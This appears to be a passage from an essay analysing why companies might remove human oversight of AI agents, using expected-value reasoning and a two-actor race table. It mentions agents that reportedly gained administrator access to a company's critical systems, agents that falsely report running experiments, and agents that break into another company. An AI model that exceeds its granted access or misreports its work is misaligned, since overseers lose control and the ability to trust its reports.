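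Commercial pressure is probably weaker on a company's internal use of AI than on the products it sells to customers. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that development must be safe inside the company too, but that the company has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A company can decline to release a model and still use it for its own research. Customers then never see the mistakes they would have punished, but the model might still help the company pull ahead of its rivals.

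An actor that expects a decisive lead may ignore even large penalties. Suppose a company believes that overtaking everyone else would be worth $10 billion, and that each year without human checks raises its chance of doing so by one percentage point. Removing the checks would then be worth an average of $100 million a year to the company, five times the $20 million in expected damages from the first example. The company may be quite wrong, but it will act on its belief. It may also hope that by the time a court rules, it will be rich or powerful enough for the ruling to do it little harm.

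### When the error hits the defector itself

All of these actors lose when an error ruins their own projects. Knight would have lost its $460 million even if no regulator or customer had been watching. A drone that attacks its own side weakens the army that sent it, and an agent that corrupts a laboratory's data sets the research back. The loss depends on the system's errors and on how much power the actor gives the system, so neither secrecy nor immunity from lawsuits prevents it.

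OpenAI's problems include signs of such losses. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, California alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra would also hurt an actor without customers. If an agent wrongly reports that it ran an experiment, a secret laboratory may spend months building on a result that doesn't exist.

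In the first example, an actor that no court can reach would still lose by defecting if each failure cost it more than $200 million, and would gain if each failure cost it less. So the protection works best where the actor suffers most of the damage itself, and poorly where outsiders suffer it, as when an agent breaks into another company.

Racing weakens the protection further. Suppose two actors pursue the same project, and only the first to finish gains anything. With human checks, the project takes 12 years and has a 1% chance each year of an error that ruins it. Without them, it takes ten years, but the yearly chance of ruin is 5%. An actor with no rival should keep its people, because they raise its chance of finishing from 60% to 89%. With a rival, and a coin toss if both finish together, the chances of winning are:

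| What they do | First actor wins | Second actor wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their people | 49% | 49% |
| Only the first removes them | 60% | 36% |
| Both remove them | 42% | 42% |

Each actor improves its own chance of winning by removing its people, whatever the other does. If both remove them, each is less likely to win than if both had kept them, and the chance that both projects end in ruin rises from about 1% to 16%. The actors accept this risk because finishing second is worth nothing to them, even though no liability cap or weak court shields them from the consequences of an error.

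If working without people carried more than about a 7% chance of ruin each year, an actor whose rival kept its people would do better to keep its own. But the actor would need a good estimate of its risk to know whether it was above 7%. Knight Capital misjudged its own risk after years of automated trading, and an actor trying a new kind of AI has less experience to go on.
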